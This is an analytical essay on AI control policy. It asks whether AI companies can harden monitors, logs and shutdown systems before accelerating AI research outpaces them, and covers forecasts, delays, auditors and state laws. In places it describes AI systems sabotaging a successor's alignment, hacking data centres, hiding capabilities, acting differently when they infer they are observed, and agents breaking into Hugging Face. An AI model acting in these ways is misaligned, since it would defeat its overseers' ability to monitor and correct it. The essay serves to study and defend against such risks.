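The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

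Several talks at ControlConf in April used an earlier AI Futures timeline, which gave an automated coder a 25% chance of arriving by mid-2028 and a superintelligent AI researcher the same chance by early 2029. Speakers chose that timeline because it was relatively fast, but seven months later the same project's central forecast was even faster, which is a big change for people working on control.

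Lifland and colleagues reached their new dates with several methods, including extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures and rerunning their own model. Most methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. METR's report was the largest single reason they changed their minds. Its findings were unlikely under their model, the most aggressive version of which put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026 at less than 4%.

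In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. She didn't work on METR's assessment, but her calculation depends on it too. METR, AI Futures and Cotra are therefore not independent sources. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is wrong, the other two forecasts lose much of their support.

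Clark made a slower forecast in May 2026, before METR's assessment, using mostly public evidence. He gave at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He pointed out that most AI research is patient engineering, such as enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it, so AI might automate it without having brilliant ideas. Clark helped found a company that is trying to automate AI research, which gives him both inside knowledge and a stake in the subject.

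Other researchers are divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. The team had invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

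The evidence makes a sharp acceleration in the next two years a serious possibility, but not an established fact. Disagreement among forecasters doesn't show that a company has time to wait. Safeguards take months to build, so the work has to start before that disagreement can be settled.

### Why safeguards go out of date

Each time a company adopts a more capable model, it has to test its safeguards again. Repeating the old tests would reveal some weaknesses. But if the new model works differently, the company may need different tests and even different safeguards.

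One such change would be the loss of readable reasoning, which would waste much of the work a company had put into monitors that read the chain of thought. At *ControlConf 2026*, OpenAI's Bowen Baker suggested measuring "monitorability" as how well a given monitor can predict a given property from a model's chain of thought. His team is releasing tests that track this over time. The tests could give a company some warning, but it would still need to replace the monitors.

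Continual learning would cause a different problem. Today, a company usually tests one version of a model and then runs copies of that version. A model that learns continually would keep changing as it worked, so the copy in use in June might have skills or goals that the copy tested in May didn't have. Copies doing different jobs might also become different from one another. Aryan Bhatt warned at *ControlConf 2026* that continual learning, like the loss of readable reasoning, could make current techniques obsolete.

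The company would then have to test continuously instead of once per model. Managers might also hesitate to use the containment plan on suspicion alone, because returning to an earlier version of the model would erase everything it had learned since.

Still, a lot of control work would remain useful. Access limits and a central shutdown switch don't depend on how a model reasons. A team that has practised investigating incidents will probably do better with an unfamiliar model than one that hasn't. So the premise that companies must harden safeguards against current models is largely right about monitors and capability tests, but less so about permissions, logs and shutdown systems.

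Safeguards may also be needed before superintelligence arrives. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project argued at the conference that early models couldn't take over the world directly, but that the data centres running them would give them huge leverage. In one scenario speakers discussed, a superhuman AI coder hacks its data centre or sabotages the alignment of its successor. Safeguards would have to be reliable before such a coder arrived. Control should still be feasible at that stage, but safeguards would be much less useful against a superintelligence, which control may not be able to contain at all.

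### Which steps take calendar time?

Computers can do some of the hardening quickly. A company can run a million simulated attacks overnight if it has enough chips, and AI can write many of the repairs. Other steps depend on people or on waiting to see what happens.

The outside tests of monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic each took about three weeks, not counting any repairs or retesting. Reviewers also have to learn what a new kind of agent normally does before they can recognise unusual behaviour.

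More AI activity also gives people more to supervise. The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* treats this as a central problem and tries to estimate how much research output people would have to oversee.

Faster AI research would shorten some of the waiting involved in hardening safeguards, because it would produce the necessary data sooner. Suppose a company wants to see 100,000 ordinary agent sessions before it decides how often a monitor should raise an alarm. That takes 100 days at 1,000 sessions a day, but only ten days at 10,000.

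Nobody has published a good estimate of how long it takes to harden a full set of safeguards. In an earlier example, Redwood assumed three months just to set them up, while the Center for AI Safety expects robust containment to take years. Six months is a convenient figure for an example and is probably optimistic for a company starting with little in place.

### An illustration of the timing

The numbers here are illustrative, not a forecast. They assume that hardening takes six months at today's speed and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(T/D) before hardening is finished, where T is the number of months hardening takes and D is the doubling time in months. At today's pace, that is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

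If AI made capabilities progress four times as fast, time horizons would double every 0.9 months. Whether safeguards were hardened in time would then depend on how much of the hardening work also sped up.

| Pace of AI progress | How hardening changes | Time to harden | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | No change | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| Four times as fast | No change | 6 months | About 100-fold |
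| Four times as fast | AI does half of it four times as fast | 3.75 months | About 18-fold |
| Four times as fast | AI does half of it instantly | 3 months | About 10-fold |
| Four times as fast | AI does nine-tenths of it four times as fast | 1.95 months | About 4.5-fold |
| Four times as fast | AI does all of it four times as fast | 1.5 months | 3.2-fold |

When AI does half the work four times as fast, that half takes 0.75 months instead of 3, but people still need 3 months for the other half. Making the AI even faster hardly helps, because the human half alone leaves time for tenfold growth. The company returns to its original 3.2-fold gap only if all the work speeds up fourfold. The slow steps therefore matter most, and a company that wants to keep up should identify them before research accelerates.

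METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has already doubled in speed, and the GovAI paper describes a tenfold acceleration as possible after full automation. The fourfold acceleration assumed in the example falls between these figures, but it is on top of whatever help AI gives researchers today, which the 3.6-month trend already includes.

Time horizon measures how long a task a model can finish, mostly in software, when nobody is trying to stop it. It doesn't measure the ability to defeat safeguards. The agents in METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, were much better at long projects than at stealth. A model with a time horizon 100 times as long might be only slightly better at evading a monitor, or it might have acquired one skill that makes the monitor useless.

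Even on METR's own tasks, equal multiples of the time horizon don't mean equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For models, difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily for longer tasks.

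The company's monitors will probably improve as well, because it can build them from newer models. The table leaves this out. If monitors became better at detecting sabotage as quickly as agents became better at committing it, the company might be no worse off. But it would also need time to establish that the new monitors were trustworthy.

### Would companies wait?

By default, companies have strong reasons to keep going. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected that when AI could run complete research projects, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try hard to remove people from the process. If so, competition will push companies to cut back on the steps that safeguards depend on, such as human approval and careful review.

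Companies may also increasingly reserve their best research models for internal or government use, as 17 of the 25 interviewees expected. Participants cited competitive advantage in 12 interviews and limited computing power in 10, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. A public release gives a company a deadline for finishing its tests, whereas internal use can grow gradually without one.

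It can also be hard to tell when it is time to wait. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is met if capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra thought the company had already met it.

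METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raised a similar doubt. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. At METR's rate, time horizons double once between mid-July and early November. A disagreement of a few months about a threshold would once have mattered little, but it could now take up much of the time available for hardening safeguards.

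OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work in 2026, so it is too strong to claim that companies will never wait. But the argument requires only that they wait for less time than hardening takes. If a company delays its next model by six weeks and its safeguards take six months to harden, it will still run the model for four and a half months before they are ready.

Eth and Davidson's argument allows for this uncertainty. They describe what happens if companies independently pursue their short-term interests, but note that powerful people might instead coordinate to avoid a bad outcome. Their premise is therefore a prediction about choices that the people involved could still make differently.

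### Could AI do the hardening?

If AI can speed up capabilities research, it should be able to speed up safety research too. There is already some evidence for this. Clark describes an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher gave a team of AI agents a general direction for research on supervising stronger models. The agents developed techniques that beat a baseline designed by people. But the experiment was small, and the techniques didn't carry over to a model in commercial use.

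A result from November is less encouraging. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is an important part of hardening safeguards. If AI remains bad at it while improving quickly at writing code, progress in capabilities will speed up more than work on safeguards.

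These failures may not last. Many benchmarks that models now pass easily looked very hard a year or two ago, and Clark expects automated safety research to follow the same pattern. Hardening also includes many tasks with checkable answers, such as connecting a monitor to another system or testing whether a sandbox can reach the internet. AI can probably do more than half of that work. It is less clear whether AI can take over deciding what to test and whether the results justify running a more dangerous model.

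The company also may not be able to trust the AI that does the hardening. A misaligned model could leave a weakness in the safeguards for its successor. Even honest mistakes could accumulate. Clark gives the example of an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation of AI. If errors compound, accuracy falls to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, after 50 generations and to about 61% after 500. The example assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. Hardening is supposed to correct them, but people would have to keep checking the work, so at least some of the process would still move at human speed.

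### Starting early

Companies can start hardening safeguards now, without knowing exactly what future models will be like. They can extend monitoring to every internal agent, check the network connections of test environments, keep reliable logs and practise shutting models down. Most of the failures in the July incidents involved basic precautions like these, so this work would be worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion never came.

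Early work also shortens the hardening that remains. If a company's systems already send every agent's actions to a monitor, replacing that monitor is much quicker than installing the first one. If this preparation cut the remaining work from six months to two, and progress ran at four times today's pace, time horizons would grow about 4.7-fold during hardening instead of 100-fold. That would be a bigger improvement than having AI do half the work instantly.

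Eth and Davidson recommended putting robust safeguards in place before automating AI research. At Anthropic, that automation is already well under way. Research becomes automated gradually, so a company that plans to finish its safeguards beforehand can easily start too late.

Basic safeguards are the most likely to remain effective if the way models work changes, but they won't be enough against a capable model that is scheming. An AI company still needs monitors and reviewers that can understand the models' work, and it has to test both against its current models.

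### If progress is gradual

An intelligence explosion might not happen, or might take a decade. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) sets out a sceptic's view of the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. The differences Naam later found between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google support his caution. Gradual progress would give companies time to see how each model fails and adapt their safeguards before the next one.

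But progress is already fast without an intelligence explosion. At the current rate measured by METR, models' time horizons grow 3.2-fold during six months of hardening. By the time a company's safeguards are reliable against one model, it will probably have replaced that model. The company can keep up only if most of its earlier work carries over, so that each new model needs weeks of hardening instead of months.

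The worry that safeguards won't be ready in time does not depend entirely on the most dramatic forecasts. A sudden explosion would make the problem much worse, but a company that can't harden its safeguards at today's pace is already falling behind. Gradual progress does make it more likely that safeguards will carry over to the next model, because that model will probably resemble the last one. A doubling in time horizon without a change in design is much easier to prepare for than a switch to reasoning that nobody can read.

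### Learning from incidents

Incidents may push companies to act before it is too late. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of its agents breaking into Hugging Face. Concrete failures also evidently attract attention that theoretical risks don't. According to Gioino, Chan and Manning spent most of their Washington briefing on the GovAI paper discussing failures that had already happened.

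This works only if people notice the failures and respond to them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first sign of trouble to make the connection. At today's pace, time horizons grow by a little over 40% in that time. If progress were four times as fast, they would grow about fourfold, and OpenAI might have started using a much more capable model before it understood what the previous one had done.

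There may also be too many incidents for each to serve as a warning. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused real harm. A company can learn a lot from so many cases, but its staff may get used to them and mistake an early sign of scheming for another case of an overeager agent.

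If a serious incident happened during an intelligence explosion, people would have much less time to argue about what it meant. Chan and colleagues warn that once such a period begins, "the window for action may close". Managers might have to stop a valuable model before ruling out an innocent explanation for its behavior.

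## What could get safeguards hardened in time?

Even at today's pace, companies may replace a model before they finish hardening its safeguards. Measures can help by giving companies more time, getting them to put more effort into safeguards, or letting outsiders check the result. In autumn 2026, AI companies, forecasters and lawmakers proposed measures of all three kinds, and Anthropic began trying some of them on itself.

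### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic then had (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

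Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's forecasters ran the delay through their model of AI progress and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic has delayed the run but not its research, so its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods to use in the run.

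The estimate covers only the delay to capabilities, so it leaves out anything Anthropic achieves with the six weeks, such as progress on hardening the monitors for its next model. It also leaves out any effect on other companies, which might copy the delay or use it to catch up.

It is hard to say how much AI control gains. Amodei's stated aims are better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Protecting the weights makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, but it doesn't improve the monitoring of agents inside Anthropic, where its current models are still working.

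One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the delay from an ordinary training cycle, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its chips for the later stages anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, an employee would probably expose it. That is somewhat reassuring, but an outside evaluator who could see how the chips were being used would provide much stronger assurance.

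### Waiting before a new model does research

Anthropic's other new limit is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei presents this as an experiment and wants the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

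Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same AI Futures model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Wait after each new model | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
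| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 days | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The company has to wait again for each new model, so the total delay can exceed a single wait, though the waits don't simply add up. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would come to 84 days, but Gould and Bostock estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by less than half of that, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

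All these figures come from one model with very uncertain inputs. The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A company that passed off a new version as a minor update would avoid much of the delay.

Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would provide far less time than that. Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 km/h to 85 isn't much comfort.

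A wait can still help harden safeguards if it is long enough to test them. METR's hostile tests at OpenAI and Anthropic each took about three weeks, so 14 days isn't enough for even one test, let alone repairs. Sixty days might be enough for a test, some repairs and a second test. Anthropic's wait restricts only capabilities research, however. A new model could still write code for Anthropic's products or work on the company's security systems on its first day, and control has to cover that work too.

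annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that suits control better. A company couldn't use a new version of a model for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days after it had filed the version's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. If the company changed the weights, the fingerprint would change, so the auditor could later confirm which version the company had registered without ever seeing the model. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, with exceptions for emergencies.

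Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give companies a reason to pull out fewer versions for testing. The hard part is deciding which models are "substantially more capable" than the last one, and therefore covered. The developer would make the first judgement and face a penalty if it was wrong. That gives the developer some reason to be honest, but it would still be assessing its own models.

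### Limits that apply to everyone

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The number of signatures suggests that many people inside the companies would accept a slowdown if their competitors had to slow down too.

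On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems can get (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has a more specific proposal, in which companies would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

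The proposal is attractive because the length of the delay would depend on the state of the safeguards. Perplexity is also relevant to monitoring, since OpenAI had found that models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that companies could game the measure, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly. They consider the proposal good but weaker than some alternatives.

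One alternative the AI Futures Project favours is a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His approach is closer to what control needs, but someone has to judge whether the safety measures have improved enough. Lifland thinks disputes over those judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap avoids that judgement, but it would slow research even at companies with good safeguards.

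Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree partly about what the extra time is for. Lifland is thinking of aligning superintelligent AI, which will probably take more than a few months. Hardening the monitors around next year's models is a smaller job, and two extra months could help a company substantially if it had already started.

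### Getting companies to try harder

Extra time helps only if companies use it to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic's answer is what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

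This is plausible, but it's an anecdote from someone with a stake in the theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think will get them hired. A bigger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and its example encourages others to do the same. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

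The delay at least suggests that caution needn't alarm investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

A more formal promise came on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This is a step forward for Meta and xAI, which had no public control plan in 2025. But Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and the accord is voluntary and only "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President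 Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

Liability would give companies a financial reason to harden their safeguards. Amodei thinks they should have to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability isn't enough by itself. It should work fairly well for something like the break-in at Hugging Face, where a victim can sue. It works badly for disasters too large for any company to pay for, which control researchers worry about most.

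### Testers inside the companies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. By November, Amodei wanted the law to require every frontier company to work with such evaluators. They would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate and verify that they work as described.

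There is good evidence that this sort of access helps. METR's testers found weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies' own staff had missed, and anyone working only from published documents would have been very unlikely to find them. Evaluators who stay could also check whether the fixes worked.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* collects several doubts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But auditors who have a desk at the company and go to Friday drinks with the staff may find it hard to criticise their colleagues. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Accountancy has a similar problem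 and deals with it partly by rotating auditors, and AI companies could do the same.

Both critics also worry about redactions. Anthropic may remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The company's heavy redactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed show how much these categories can cover.

The models may complicate an audit. In August, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked at an AI lab. The behaviour is harder to spot in newer models, because they don't reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older models sometimes did. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what models do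 when they don't detect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

This matters less for control than for alignment, because testers who attack the safeguards themselves don't need the real model to behave naturally. The model could still hide how capable it is, though.

The last doubt is whether there are enough qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and few such people exist outside the companies. That may be right for a complete audit, but hostile tests of monitoring take far fewer people. Suppose four companies each adopt six new models a year, and two people spend three weeks testing the safeguards each time. That comes to 4 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 144 weeks of work a year, or about three full-time jobs. Finding three people with the right skills may be hard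 but isn't impossible, and getting companies to let them in 24 times a year could be harder.

### Who sets the standard?

Krywko notes that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Without one, a company can choose an easy test and announce that it has passed. A published standard could specify how much time and access testers should have, and how companies should report the share of agent activity they monitor. It would also make results from different companies comparable, which they rarely are now.

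Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body that would write such standards. They hope to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would cover testing before release, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration.

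They based the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and it answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the planned AI body would have no government oversight, and nobody has yet explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules. Its reported focus on testing before release could also leave out internal deployment, where control matters most.

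Self-regulation has some support. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a voluntary framework from the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, but says it leaves questions open. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues against trusting the industry to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei could still be right about the remedy, but if the three leading companies both write the standards and certify the auditors, they may decertify auditors they find too strict.

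### Checking without seeing everything

Companies often refuse access because they don't want outsiders to see their research. The kind of secure hardware Tanya Verma of Tinfoil described at *ControlConf 2026* could weaken that excuse. The company and the auditor would first agree on a program, such as one that counts how many of the agents' actions a monitor read. A protected part of a chip would run the program on the company's logs, keeping the data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator couldn't read it. The chip would then sign the result to prove that it ran the agreed program, and the auditor would receive the result without seeing the logs.

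This should suit simple measurements such as coverage, and it could run every day instead of once a year. Its main weakness is that the chip can only process the data it receives. If the company leaves one group of agents out of its logs, the signed result will be correct for those logs but misleading about the company's agents as a whole. That could plausibly happen, since most of the failures of July 2026 occurred in tests outside the companies' normal monitoring. Someone would still have to go into the company and look for agents missing from the logs.

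### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's has been in force for nearly a year, and the other two take effect in January.

| Law | What bears on internal safeguards | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
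| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The dates and reporting duties come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

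SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer also has to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. A company could meet both duties with a weak monitor, because they only require it to describe and report. The 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident, so a company that does little monitoring will have few incidents to report.

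The Illinois law comes closest to making companies prove that their safeguards work, but its audits may come too late. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, the year before the first audits are due. Even if this happens a year later than they expect, companies would have little time to act on the audit results.

None of the main federal proposals is law. As of 4 December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major ones. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

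- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval at release would come after the model had already been at work inside the company.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027 they would begin in mid-2028.

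The AI Kill Switch Act is also still a bill. It will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before the new one sits in January, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

Amodei wants a federal law that lets the government block internal training and deployment as well as public releases, and that leaves states free to set stricter rules. Lifland expects many problems with the power to block models, but supports it because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

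### The case against fixed rules

AI safety methods are changing so quickly that a detailed law could require the wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed. In early 2026, a legislator might reasonably have required every company to use one control method, monitoring its models' chains of thought. By September, OpenAI had reported that its new model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. Under that law, companies would have had to keep paying for a weakened safeguard, and some would probably have treated compliance as enough.

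California lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the power to verify it. Ziosi and colleagues think this can produce the information that later laws will need. The approach depends on how well the state verifies the evidence, and they say California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems. A law could also require companies to report results, such as what share of their agents' work they monitor and how many simulated attacks the monitors caught. Companies would have an incentive to make the attacks easy to catch, so someone else would have to design them.

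The other objection is that strict rules favour large companies, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. Whether a rule favours large companies depends on what it requires. The computing cost of monitoring grows with the number of agents, so it takes a similar share of a small company's budget and a large one's. Building the system, staffing it around the clock and hosting auditors cost about the same for any company, so they take a much larger share of a small company's budget. New York protects start-ups by applying its requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but this also exempts any small developer that builds a dangerous model. Building one may become easier as AI does more of the research.
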